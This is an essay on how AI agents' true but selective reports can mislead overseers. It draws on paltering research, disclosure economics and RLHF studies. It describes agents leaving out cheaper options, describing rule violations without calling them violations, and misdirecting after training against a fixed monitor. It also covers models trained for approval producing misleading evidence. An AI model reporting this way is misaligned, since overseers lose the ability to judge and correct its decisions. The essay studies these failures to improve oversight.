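With the explanations, accuracy rises by seven points even though the overseer approves 50% more bad plans. The explanations prevent 90 needless refusals but lead to 20 more bad approvals, so they do more harm than good if a bad approval is more than 4.5 times as harmful as a needless refusal. Losing a database could easily be far more than 4.5 times as harmful as calling an engineer unnecessarily. The more often an agent is right, the higher the average score people get by approving whatever it proposes.

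## How a true report can mislead

An overseer can approve a bad plan after reading a report in which every sentence is true. In the database example, A did save $370,000 compared with B, but the overseer wrongly assumes that the agent would have mentioned a cheaper option if it knew of one. People make assumptions like this all the time, and conversation would be very slow if they didn't.

### What a report implies

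The philosopher Paul Grice explained these assumptions in *Logic and Conversation*, a 1967 lecture that he published in 1975. He argued that people in conversation expect each other to follow four maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

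Listeners use these expectations to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Grice called this implied meaning an implicature. In his best-known example, a tutor writes a reference for a student applying for a job in philosophy and praises only the student's English and regular attendance. The reader knows that the tutor could have commented on the student's philosophy and that an employer would want to hear about it, so the reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy, although the tutor never says so.

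An overseer can reason in the same way about the sentence "I switched to the standby copy rather than restoring the backup, which saved 370 thousand dollars":

1. The agent is trying to help me judge its choice.
2. The most helpful comparison would be with the best alternative.
3. The agent compared A with B.
4. So B was the best alternative.

The conclusion is false, because C and D were both far cheaper than B.

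A report that gives a single reason has a similar effect. Suppose the agent writes that it switched without calling the engineer because a sale had tripled orders. The overseer expects a helpful speaker to mention every reason that mattered, and so concludes that the sale alone explains the decision. But three other causes were equally necessary, and the overseer might now accept unapproved switches as an unavoidable result of sales instead of turning on the missing approval setting. Kirfel and colleagues' experiments showed that listeners also infer how the causes combined from which one the speaker cites.

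Grice noted that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction. The report "I chose A rather than B, though B was not the closest alternative" is consistent, and an overseer who reads it knows to ask what the closest alternative was. A lie can't be repaired this way, because adding the truth would contradict it.

Whether a report implies that B was the main rival also depends on who chose the foil. If the overseer asked, "Why didn't you restore the backup?", an answer about B does not imply this, because the agent was only answering the question. The same is true if the overseer knows that a company rule requires every report to compare the choice with B. The inference is most dangerous when the agent chooses the foil and the overseer assumes that it chose helpfully.

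### Paltering

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of true statements to create a false impression. It gives the example of President Clinton, who told an interviewer in 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The statement was true because the relationship had ended months earlier, but many viewers concluded that there had never been one.

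The table shows how paltering differs from other ways of reporting. In every row, the agent knows that D was cheaper than A.

| | Example |
|---|---|
| Lie | The overseer asks whether anything was cheaper, and the agent replies, "No, A was the cheapest option." |
| Palter | The overseer asks the same question, and the agent replies, "A saved 370 thousand dollars compared with restoring the backup." |
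| Passive omission | The overseer remarks that A must have been the cheapest option, and the agent doesn't correct them. |
| Honest summary | The agent writes, "A cost 30 thousand dollars. Calling the engineer would have cost 20 thousand, but the shop would have had to stop taking orders." It leaves out the log entries behind these figures. |

A palter and an honest summary both consist of true statements and leave things out, but the palterer expects the listener to draw a false conclusion. An agent that had never thought of D could not palter about it, even if it wrote the same words.

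Passive omission requires the listener to already hold a false belief or to fail to ask, so it is rarer in written reports than it might seem. The statements in a report encourage the reader to draw conclusions about what it leaves out. An agent that writes "A saved 370 thousand dollars", knowing what the overseer will conclude, is doing more than omitting D.

### How palterers and their targets see it

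Rogers and colleagues studied paltering in negotiations, where one side often knows something the other needs to know. In a survey of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52 percent said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21 percent said they told outright lies. Thirty-two percent of the executives considered their palters honest, while 5 percent considered their lies honest.

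The survey calls for some caution because other researchers have accused one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, of falsifying data in other studies, which she denies. Three of her four co-authors say she helped collect the data for this survey but not for the paper's other studies, according to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where they state where the paper's data came from. The fourth says he doesn't know.

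The other studies also found that people would rather palter than lie. In one, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start, and a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Half could tell the truth or lie, and the rest could tell the truth or palter by saying that the car had recently started in freezing weather. Participants earned a dollar if the car sold. Lying gave them an 80 percent chance of a sale, paltering 60 percent and honesty 30 percent. Although paltering was less likely than lying to produce a sale, 71 percent of those who could palter did so, compared with 55 percent of those who could lie.

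The study most relevant to oversight measured how a palter affects the listener's beliefs and decisions. Eighty students each played a landowner and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth much more if the buyer planned to develop it commercially, which this buyer did. The researchers instructed each seller to ask about this directly. Depending on the group, the buyer told the truth, falsely claimed to be planning homes, or paltered, for example by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before." The sellers later learned the truth.

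| | Buyer told the truth | Buyer paltered | Buyer lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | 92% | 8% | 3% |
| Average lowest price they would accept | $53.6 million | $46.5 million | $45.2 million |
| Trust in the buyer before learning the truth (out of 7) | 4.67 | 5.05 | 4.82 |
| Buyer's honesty, rated after learning the truth (out of 7) | 5.99 | 2.98 | 2.32 |

The palter worked about as well as the lie, and none of the differences between those two columns was statistically significant. The sellers had asked the right question but accepted an answer that avoided it. Before they learned they had been misled, they trusted their buyers as much as sellers in the honest group did. An overseer's trust in an agent is therefore poor evidence that the agent's reports are not misleading.

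Palterers judge themselves more kindly than their targets do. When 258 people considered the same misleading reply about a car, those playing the seller rated the seller's ethics at 3.42 out of 7, and those playing the buyer rated them at 2.49. In an online version of the land negotiation, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, while their sellers rated it at 2.8. Of the buyers told to answer accurately and directly, 20 percent paltered anyway. Telling an agent to be accurate may also not fully prevent paltering if the agent takes this to mean only that each sentence must be true.

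People also judged a palter more harshly when it answered a direct question. Among 255 people who imagined having paltered about a car's engine, those whose buyer had asked about the engine rated their own ethics at 2.74, compared with 3.41 for those whose buyer hadn't.

### Whether misleading is better than lying

In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), the philosopher Jennifer Saul argues that in most situations, misleading someone with the truth is no better than lying to them. In one of her examples, a guest with a peanut allergy asks whether the food contains peanuts. The cook, who wants to harm the guest and has used peanut oil, truthfully says that he didn't put any peanuts in. Saul thinks a lie would have been no worse. Many people think misleading is less bad than lying, and one common argument is that the listener shares responsibility for the false belief because they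 chose to infer something the speaker never stated. Saul replies that a victim's share of responsibility does not make the wrongdoer's act any better. She makes an exception for special settings such as courtrooms, where lawyers have the job of asking follow-up questions.

In *Liar!* (2013), Jonathan Webber argues that lying does more damage than misleading to a practice everyone depends on. A speaker caught lying loses credibility for everything they assert, but one caught misleading may lose it only for what they imply, so listeners can still rely on their literal words. In *Better Lie!* (2014), Clea Rees argues that misleading is generally worse. A liar exploits only the listener's trust in what the speaker asserts. A misleading speaker also exploits the listener's willingness to cooperate by working out what the speaker means.

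Webber's argument has some practical value for an overseer. If an agent palters but never lies, the overseer can learn the truth with a closed question such as "Was any option you knew of cheaper than A? Answer yes or no." This method fails if the agent also lies. But the sellers in the land negotiation asked a yes-or-no question, and they didn't notice or didn't object when they got neither answer. The overseer would have to insist on a yes or no, and would need some idea of what the agent might be hiding.

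Rees's argument applies to overseers who check reports against the logs. They would catch the agent if it falsely claimed that the backup failed its last test, but the log would confirm its true statement that A was 370 thousand dollars cheaper than B. A palter does as much harm as a lie while it goes unnoticed, and an audit of individual statements is less likely to catch it.

### Omission and paltering in language models

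AI agents' reports leave out most of what the agents do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared 5,115 working sessions with the agents' own reports of them. The median session contained 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4 percent of the actions. Reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete when the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written. The amount a report omits is therefore a weak sign of trouble and matters less than what it omits.

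*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) looked at one thing overseers need to know, which is whether the agent broke a rule. The table shows how five models reported violations in a sample of runs.

| Model | Runs | Falsely claimed compliance | Described the act, but not as a violation | Disclosed the violation, with or without a justification | Left it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
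| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 20 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Only two of the 99 reports left the act out, but 35 described it without saying that it broke a rule. "I switched the database at 2:14 without contacting the engineer" fully discloses the violation to an overseer who knows the company's procedure, but sounds like routine work to one who doesn't. These models are not representative. Models that broke more rules tended to disclose them less often, and six others in the study, which broke fewer, each disclosed the violation in most of their runs. False claims also remain a serious problem, as *Unfinished-Bench* found here and *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found with agents that had not finished reviewing their files.

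An agent can also distract from the real cause by naming other possible causes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, using small models playing professional roles. In one scenario, the agent has deliberately miscalculated a client's tax return to trigger an audit, and the client asks why the audit happened. The agent replies that audits can follow from arithmetic mistakes, missing information or changes in tax law. This is true of audits in general but hides the cause of this one. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded each answer, recording "misdirection" when it presented innocent causes as the main explanation or an equally good one, and "fabrication" when it contained a materially false statement.

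Before any further training, the three models misdirected in 66 to 98 percent of cases and fabricated in 33 to 58 percent. Li and colleagues then trained them with a fixed monitor that penalised answers it judged deceptive. Fabrication by one model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 33 to 1 percent, but its misdirection rose from 86 to 95 percent, so nearly all of its misdirection no longer involved a material falsehood. The other two models also fabricated much less, but misdirected in 85 and 98 percent of cases. When Li and colleagues trained the monitor along with the agent, misdirection fell to between 2 and 4 percent. The results show that an agent can stop making false statements and remain just as misleading. However, the scenarios gave the models something to hide, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents misdirect in ordinary work.

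*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured paltering more directly, as one of four kinds of statement made without regard for the truth. The others are empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words" and unverified claims. In the paper's example of paltering, an assistant praises an investment fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks.

They also devised a "Bullshit Index", which compares what a model believes with what it claims:

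index = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to a statement, *y* is 1 if it claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims the statement is false, and *r* is the correlation between the two. An index near 1 means that the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs. An index near 0 means that they follow its beliefs closely or consistently reverse them, as they would if it lied systematically. But the index can't detect paltering, because a misleading report can consist entirely of claims that match the model's beliefs, as the report of a 370 thousand dollar saving does. Liang and colleagues therefore had a language model judge separately whether the responses contained paltering.

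Their shopping experiment estimated how much each kind of statement reduced the value customers got from their purchases. In this simulated shop, the assistant knew the products' features, while customers could see only the prices. Before training, a palter reduced the value by 0.49 on the study's scale and an unverified claim by 0.58, which was not a significant difference. After training that rewarded the assistant for satisfying users, it paltered more often, and each palter reduced the value by 0.89. The figure for an unverified claim hardly changed, at 0.53, so paltering was now the most harmful of the four kinds of statement.

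Paltering also increased when models reasoned in writing before they answered, and when they had to serve both the user and an institution with different interests. The database agent similarly answers to an overseer who wants good decisions and a manager who wants the shop open. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, so the exact rates are out of date. The rates are also uncertain because the people who labelled the responses agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance agreement.

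### When an omission is misleading

A report that left nothing out would be as long as the log, so designers need some way to tell a harmless omission from a misleading one. They could ask whether the agent intended to mislead, whether it could have predicted that the overseer would form a false belief, or whether the overseer would have decided differently with the missing information. These standards disagree about several cases, assuming that the overseer would have preferred D to A:

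| What the agent does | Intent to mislead | Predictable false belief | Changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out D to win approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knows of D, but uses a template that compares A only with B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never thinks of D | No | No | Yes |
| Mentions one up-to-date standby copy when there are two | No | Yes | No |
| Hides a failed first attempt in order to look competent | Yes | Yes | No |

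Intent separates paltering from an honest mistake, and Liang and colleagues include it in their definition. It matters because an agent that tries to mislead its overseer about something trivial may do the same about something important. But intent is hard to establish from a report, and the low agreement among Liang and colleagues' raters suggests that people would often disagree about it. A definition that requires intent also leaves out the template, which costs the company the same 10 thousand dollars as a deliberate palter.

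Researchers can test for false beliefs without knowing what the agent was thinking. They can give a report to several people and ask what they now believe, as Rogers and colleagues did when they asked the sellers what the buyer was planning. This test catches the template, but it also catches far too many other reports. Almost any summary leaves its readers with some false beliefs, for example about the number of standby copies, and a report that corrected them all would be unreadable.

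The third standard counts only the omissions that affect what the overseer does. Suppose 90 of 100 trial overseers approve A when the report compares it only with B, but 35 approve it when the report also mentions D. If the other 55 choose D instead, leaving D out costs an average of 0.55 × $10,000, or $5,500, per decision, which easily justifies adding a sentence about it. If mentioning the second standby copy changes nobody's decision, the agent can leave it out. Rogers and colleagues' prices and Liang and colleagues' purchases are also measures of what people do.

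This is the best standard for deciding what a report must contain. But overseers sometimes change their minds for bad reasons, so the standard should count only changes that a reasonable overseer would stand by after learning all the facts. It should also cover later decisions, such as whether to keep using the agent. Knowing about the hidden first attempt wouldn't affect whether the overseer approved A, but it might well affect whether they trusted the agent with the next failure. The agent's training belongs in a report for the same reason.

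Omissions that are harmless individually can also mislead when combined. Suppose nobody can reach the engineer, and the overseer must choose between A at 30 thousand dollars and C at 60 thousand. The agent leaves out two risks, each of which adds 20 thousand to the expected cost of A. Either risk alone would raise that cost to 50 thousand, and A would still be the better choice. Both together raise it to 70 thousand, so the overseer should choose C. An agent that tested each omission separately would leave out both risks without noticing that the report was misleading.

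Finally, an agent can't apply this standard to an option it never thought of. Making the agent more honest would reveal D only if the agent had been hiding it.

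## What a comparison proves when the agent picks the options

The report on the failing database proves that A was cheaper than B. It may also give the overseer some reason to think that A was the best option, depending on how the agent picked B. A short calculation shows how much the method of picking B can matter.

### Five options and one comparison

Suppose an agent picks one of five options without regard to its value to the overseer. If all rankings of the options are equally likely, the agent picks the best one 20 percent of the time. If it then compares its choice with the worst of the other four, the comparison favours the choice unless the choice is the worst of the five. The agent can therefore report a favourable comparison 80 percent of the time.

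The best option wins every comparison. The chance that a winning choice is the best one is therefore the chance that the choice is best, divided by the chance that it wins. Against the worst rival, this is 20/80, or 25 percent. Against a random rival the choice wins half the time, which gives 20/50, or 40 percent. Against the best rival it wins only when it is the best of all, so a win is proof. The same reasoning works for any number of options, *n*:

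| Foil | Chance of winning | Chance that a winner is the best option | With 5 options | With 20 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of the rest | (*n* − 1)/*n* | 1/(*n* − 1) | 25% | 5% |
| Random | 1/2 | 2/*n* | 40% | 10% |
| Best of the rest | 1/*n* | 1 | 100% | 100% |

With 20 options, a win over the worst rival raises the chance that the choice is best only from 5 percent to 5.3 percent. An overseer who wrongly assumes that the agent drew the foil at random will think the chance is 10 percent.

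Even a long comparison can leave much doubt about whether the agent's choice is best if the agent still picks the foils. When a choice from *n* options beats its *m* worst rivals, the chance that it is the best option is 1/(*n* − *m*). An agent with five options could show that its choice beats three of the four rivals, and there would still be an even chance that the one it left out was better. If someone else had drawn the three rivals at random and the choice beat them all, the chance that it was the best option would be (*m* + 1)/*n*, or 80 percent.

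Most agents choose better than chance. Suppose an agent picks the best of five options 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. Its choice beats the worst option in 90 percent of cases, so winning that comparison raises the chance that the choice is best from 60 to 67 percent. The overseer's confidence in this agent should come almost entirely from its record.

### When silence counts as bad news

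Sellers pick their comparisons too. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) imagines a furnace salesman whose chart shows one model with a lower lifetime cost. A buyer could assume the worst about anything the chart leaves out. Economists have shown that, under certain conditions, such a buyer learns everything that matters.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product. A buyer who expects higher quality buys more, and the salesman's commission rises with the amount sold.

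Suppose quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and every salesman can prove his product's quality at no cost. If all of them kept quiet, buyers would expect a quality of 3, so salesmen with a 4 or a 5 would speak up. Buyers would then expect silent salesmen to have a 2 on average, so those with a 3 would speak up as well. That would leave only 1s and 2s, which average 1.5, so those with a 2 would also speak up. Only salesmen with a 1 have nothing to gain from speaking, so buyers can infer that a silent salesman has a 1.

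In Milgrom's shorter proof, the salesman can always reveal everything, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full truth would. A rational buyer's estimates must be right on average, so if they are never too low, they can never be too high either and must always be correct. Milgrom notes that this is essentially Grossman's argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

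If the argument held for decision reports, overseers would not need to know about D. They could refuse any proposal whose report compared it with only one alternative, and the agent would have to describe the others to get approval. But the argument has three conditions that a weaker overseer often can't meet.

The receiver must know what the sender could have disclosed. Milgrom points out that his model in effect lets the buyer verify statements such as "I have reported everything I know". He suggests making the number of pieces of data uncertain and impossible to verify, but doesn't pursue the idea. Suppose instead that half of the salesmen in the example have no proof of quality, and buyers can't tell which half. Salesmen with proof of a 3, 4 or 5 still disclose it, but those with proof of a 1 or a 2 can hide among the salesmen who have none. The average quality among silent salesmen is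 about 2.6, and only 29 percent of them are hiding anything. An overseer who doesn't know how many options the agent found is in the same position as these buyers.

Disclosure must also be verifiable. The overseer can check the drawbacks of switching to the standby copy, but those of calling the engineer are only estimates. An agent under pressure to mention D could do so but overstate its drawbacks.

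Finally, disclosure must take no effort from either side. An agent can easily write a long report, but the overseer needs time to read it. Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only some of the data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable items. Suppose the agent tested the standby copy five times, with independent scores that were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The report has room for two scores, and the agent shows the best two, a 90 and a 70. A reader who takes these as typical will expect an average of 80. If the reader knows they are the best two of five, they will infer that the other three were below 70 and probably averaged about 35, which makes the overall average about 53.

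Even when a game meets these conditions, people may not be suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a simple game between senders, who had private information, and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Unless they received repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, in both their actions and their stated beliefs.

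In the salesman example, if buyers took silence to mean a quality of 2.5, salesmen with a 1 or a 2 would keep quiet, and buyers would overestimate their products by 1 on average. Overseers are likely to make the same mistake because they seldom get feedback that might correct it. When an agent leaves out D and the company approves A, the shop comes back online and nobody learns that D would have cost less. A company could supply some of this feedback by auditing a sample of old reports and telling overseers what the agent had left out.

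### Limiting what the agent may propose

An overseer can also influence the agent's choice without learning about the other options. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2008) studies a principal who lets an agent with different preferences choose a project. The principal can verify the chosen project's features but can't see which others were available or pay the agent for choosing well. The principal can only decide in advance which kinds of project to permit.

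Their work began with a question about company mergers. A regulator who wants to maximise the combined gains of firms and consumers could permit any merger that increases the total. But a firm with two possible mergers will then propose the more profitable one, even if the other would increase the total more. A stricter rule that blocks any merger harmful to consumers may force the firm to propose the better one. However, if the harmful merger is the only one available, the stricter rule blocks it even when the firm's gain would outweigh the harm.

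In the general model, each project is worth *u* to the agent and *v* + α*u* to the principal, where α is the weight the principal gives to the agent's interests. Armstrong and Vickers proved that the best policy is to permit a project only if *v* is at least *r*(*u*), a threshold that depends on *u*. If the agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from, this policy forbids some projects that would benefit the principal. The principal loses almost nothing by forbidding a barely worthwhile project, and the agent may then choose a much better one. The gap between the best threshold and one that permits every beneficial project widens as *u* increases.

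*A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance* describes two projects. Project A gives the agent 9 and the principal 10, and is always available. Project B gives the agent 7 and the principal 100, but is available only 70 percent of the time. If the principal accepts any beneficial project, the agent always proposes A, and the principal gets 10. If the principal forbids A, it gets B when B is available and nothing otherwise, for an average of 70. The principal can do slightly better by committing to accept A three times in four. Proposing A is then worth an average of 6.75 to the agent, less than the 7 from B, so the agent proposes B whenever it can, and the principal's average rises to 72.25.

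The database's owner could apply the same idea by forbidding the agent to spend more than 25 thousand dollars on an outage. Of the four options, only D costs less than that, so an agent that preferred to work alone would have to call the engineer. But suppose nobody can reach the engineer on one night in ten. The limit would save 10 thousand dollars on each of the other nine nights, or 90 thousand in total, so it would be worth having only if the outage on the tenth night cost the company less than 90 thousand dollars above the cost of A.

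Armstrong and Vickers also found that, under some conditions, the principal should permit a smaller share of projects when the agent has more to choose from. With more options, the agent is more likely to have one that suits both sides. This gives a company a reason to set stricter limits for an agent that is good at finding options, even if it is no less trustworthy than its predecessor.

The result changes if the agent must work to find projects. In a second version of the model, the principal may still forbid some good projects, but may also permit some harmful ones to give the agent a reason to search. In both versions, the principal must be able to judge the proposed project. If the database agent can describe a $30,000 switch as costing $24,000 and the overseer can't tell, the limit achieves nothing.

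### Recommending what looks good

In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) examined advice that the decision-maker can't verify. The adviser knows the values of several projects, and the decision-maker doesn't. They agree about which project is best and disagree only about an outside option, such as funding no project, which is worth something to the decision-maker and nothing to the adviser.

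In their example, project one is worth either 1 or 7, and project two is worth either 4 or 6. Each value is equally likely and the two are independent, so the averages are 4 and 5. Suppose the outside option is worth 5.2. The four possible cases are equally likely:

| Project one | Project two | Better project | What the adviser recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | One | One |
| 7 | 6 | One | One |
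| 1 | 6 | Two | Two |
| 1 | 4 | Two | One a third of the time, otherwise two |

If the adviser always recommended the better project, a recommendation of project one would mean that it was worth 7. A recommendation of project two would mean only that project one was worth 1, so project two's expected value would still be 5. The decision-maker would reject project two and take the outside option. Although project one has the lower average value, it looks better when recommended than project two does.

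The adviser therefore sometimes recommends project one when project two is better, which Che and colleagues call pandering. Because it does this in some of the cases where project two is worth less, the expected value of project two when recommended rises to 5.2. The decision-maker always accepts project one when it is recommended and accepts project two a quarter of the time. When the values are 1 and 4, the adviser expects to get 1 from recommending either project, so it has no reason to change its behaviour.

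Both sides lose from this. The decision-maker's average payoff is 5.75, but it would be 6 if they let the adviser decide. As the outside option's value rises from 5 to 5.5, the adviser panders more and the decision-maker's payoff falls from 6 to 5.5. Above 5.5, no recommendation is convincing and the decision-maker always takes the outside option.

Che and colleagues proved that a similar pattern holds for a much broader class of projects. When the outside option is poor, advice is honest. When it is moderately good, advice is biased towards whichever project looks better, and when it is very good, advice is useless. They also showed that committing to an acceptance rule in advance reduces pandering but usually doesn't eliminate it. In the example, pandering is eliminated if the decision-maker promises to accept project two a quarter of the time, whatever they later infer. The adviser can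 then recommend honestly, and the average payoff rises to about 6.1.

For the database agent, calling the engineer may be the outside option. Suppose the agent shares the company's preferences among the three automatic repairs but has learned in training to value a repair only if it finishes the job itself. It concludes from thousands of log lines that repairing the database in place would be best, but it can't summarise the evidence convincingly. The standby copy has a clean test result that anyone can understand. If the overseer would otherwise call the engineer, the agent has a reason to recommend the standby copy, and the company gets the worse repair.

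A more encouraging result from Che and colleagues is that an adviser never benefits from hiding a project it can prove is available. The decision-maker would reject project two if it were the only project, because its average value of 5 is below 5.2, but sometimes accepts it when it has a rival to beat. Presenting alternatives honestly can therefore help an agent win approval. However, this result depends on the adviser and decision-maker agreeing about which project is best. An agent that prefers A when the overseer would prefer D has a reason to leave D out of the report.

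### What report rules can achieve

The five-option calculation supports requiring the report to compare the choice with its strongest rival, whoever names the foil. The agent should also state how many options it considered. If it always chooses the best option it has thought of, that choice will beat every rival it knows about, so winning the comparison is no evidence that it found the best option overall. The number of options is informative because an agent that thought of three out of five at random has a 60 percent chance of having found the best one.

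Fixed headings can make omissions informative again. If every report must give the cost of asking a human, the overseer knows that the agent could have disclosed it and can refuse a report that leaves it blank. This restores the first condition of Milgrom's argument, but only for the options on the form. Overseers must also be willing to refuse incomplete reports, because a blank line puts no pressure on the agent if they habitually overlook it.

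A limit on what the agent may propose works better than a comparison when the overseer can check the proposal but not the alternatives. It also gives the overseer nothing extra to read. The limit should depend on features that are hard to misstate, such as whether the agent will change the database without approval.

Rules that demand a clear advantage over the foil need care because they can encourage pandering. A company that required every report to show a dollar saving would encourage its agent to choose options whose savings are easy to document. It would do better to let the agent mark some recommendations as hard to demonstrate. The company would decide in advance how often to accept these and check later how they turned out.

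### Hidden options and options the agent missed

Two agents could give an overseer the same true sentence, that A was better than two other options, when there were five options in all. The first agent thought of only three of the five, selected at random, and honestly chose the best of them. The second knew all five, chose without regard to the overseer's interests, and compared its choice with the two worst rivals. The first agent's choice is the best of the five 60 percent of the time. When the second agent's choice beats both rivals, it is the best of the five only 33 percent of the time.

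Suppose the overseer initially considers the two kinds of agent equally likely. The honest agent can always write this report, while the other can write it only 60 percent of the time, so the report makes it slightly more likely that the agent is honest. Allowing for both kinds of agent, the chance that A is the best option is 50 percent.

The two agents respond differently to pressure. If an overseer refuses every incomplete report, the agent that hid D has a reason to reveal it. The agent that missed D might search again and find it, but it might also invent a weak alternative to satisfy the overseer, or leave the shop offline while it looks. Similarly, a spending limit makes the agent that hid D propose it immediately, but leaves the other agent without a plan until it finds one.

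If the company punishes an agent for concealing D but not for overlooking it, an agent that prefers A has a reason not to look for D. Without looking, it would pass any test of honesty, because its report would contain everything it knew. To prevent this, the company would have to set a standard for how thoroughly the agent searches as well as for what it reports, but searching takes time that a shop with a failing database may not have.

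## Training an agent to explain: approval or correct decisions

An agent can follow rules about what a report must contain and still write it in many different ways. How it writes the report depends on its training. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which each of a model's many outputs receives a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers could reward a decision report when the overseer accepts the agent's proposal, or when the overseer makes the correct decision about it.

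### Two rewards for the same report

The approval reward is 1 if the overseer accepts the proposal and 0 if they refuse it. The decision reward is 1 if the overseer accepts a right proposal or refuses a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. Both rewards favour acceptance when the proposal is right, but when it is wrong, the approval reward still favours acceptance while the decision reward favours refusal.

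Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, of which 70 are right, and can write either persuasive or informative reports about them.

| | Persuasive reports | Informative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted (out of 70) | 69 | 63 |
| Wrong proposals accepted (out of 30) | 26 | 6 |
| Approvals | 95 | 69 |
| Correct decisions | 73 | 87 |

Training on approval would produce the persuasive reports, and training on correct decisions would produce the informative ones. The persuasive reports prevent six needless refusals here but cause 20 more bad approvals.

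The decision reward doesn't always favour informative reports, though, because it measures average accuracy, and approving readily is usually correct when the agent is usually right. If overseers kept accepting right and wrong proposals at these rates, persuasive reports would score higher once the agent was right more than about 89 percent of the time. Developers of a very reliable agent would therefore have to give bad approvals extra weight. If the agent were right 99 percent of the time, a bad approval would have to count about 13 times as much as a needless refusal before informative reports scored higher.

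The decision reward also has a loophole if it trains the agent's choice of plan as well as its report. An agent that proposed deleting the database and plainly described the consequences would earn full reward every time the overseer refused. Developers can prevent this by rewarding good proposals separately, or by keeping the proposal fixed while they train the report.

### What training for approval teaches

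Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chatbots, uses a reward similar to the approval reward. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the chatbot trains to score well with that model. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which human evaluators tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

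Flattery is fairly easy to notice, but the same kind of training might also make wrong answers harder to detect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The study compared people's judgments of each model's output from before and after RLHF. For the passages, the researchers tried one reward based on human judgments of similar arguments and another based on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had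 shown that people mostly wrote simple tests.

| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Mistaken judgments, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more correct. On the passages, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, chose misleading quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. In one case, its program passed every test an evaluator tried but only 26.8 percent of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3 percent of the full set. Evaluators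 spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't making less effort.

Later work has made these figures hard to rely on. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They still accept that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. The original study is therefore useful as a catalogue of ways to win approval with a wrong answer, but not as an estimate of how often ordinary training teaches them. Its models were also small and are now very old.

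### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Wen and colleagues' evaluators could see the whole passage or program but ran short of time. An overseer reading a decision report has a further problem, because the report leaves out most of what the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically what RLHF teaches an agent when evaluators see only part of its behaviour.

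They distinguish the true value of what an agent did from its apparent value, which is what the evaluator expects it to be worth after seeing the available evidence. Averaged over many runs,

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

The overestimate is how much the evaluator overrates the agent, counting only the runs they rate too highly. The underestimate is how much they underrate it, counting only the runs they rate too low. Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators tend to choose the run that looks better to them, more reliably when the gap is larger, and that what happened in a run fully determines what evaluators see. Under these assumptions, RLHF with enough comparisons produces the agent with the highest apparent value.

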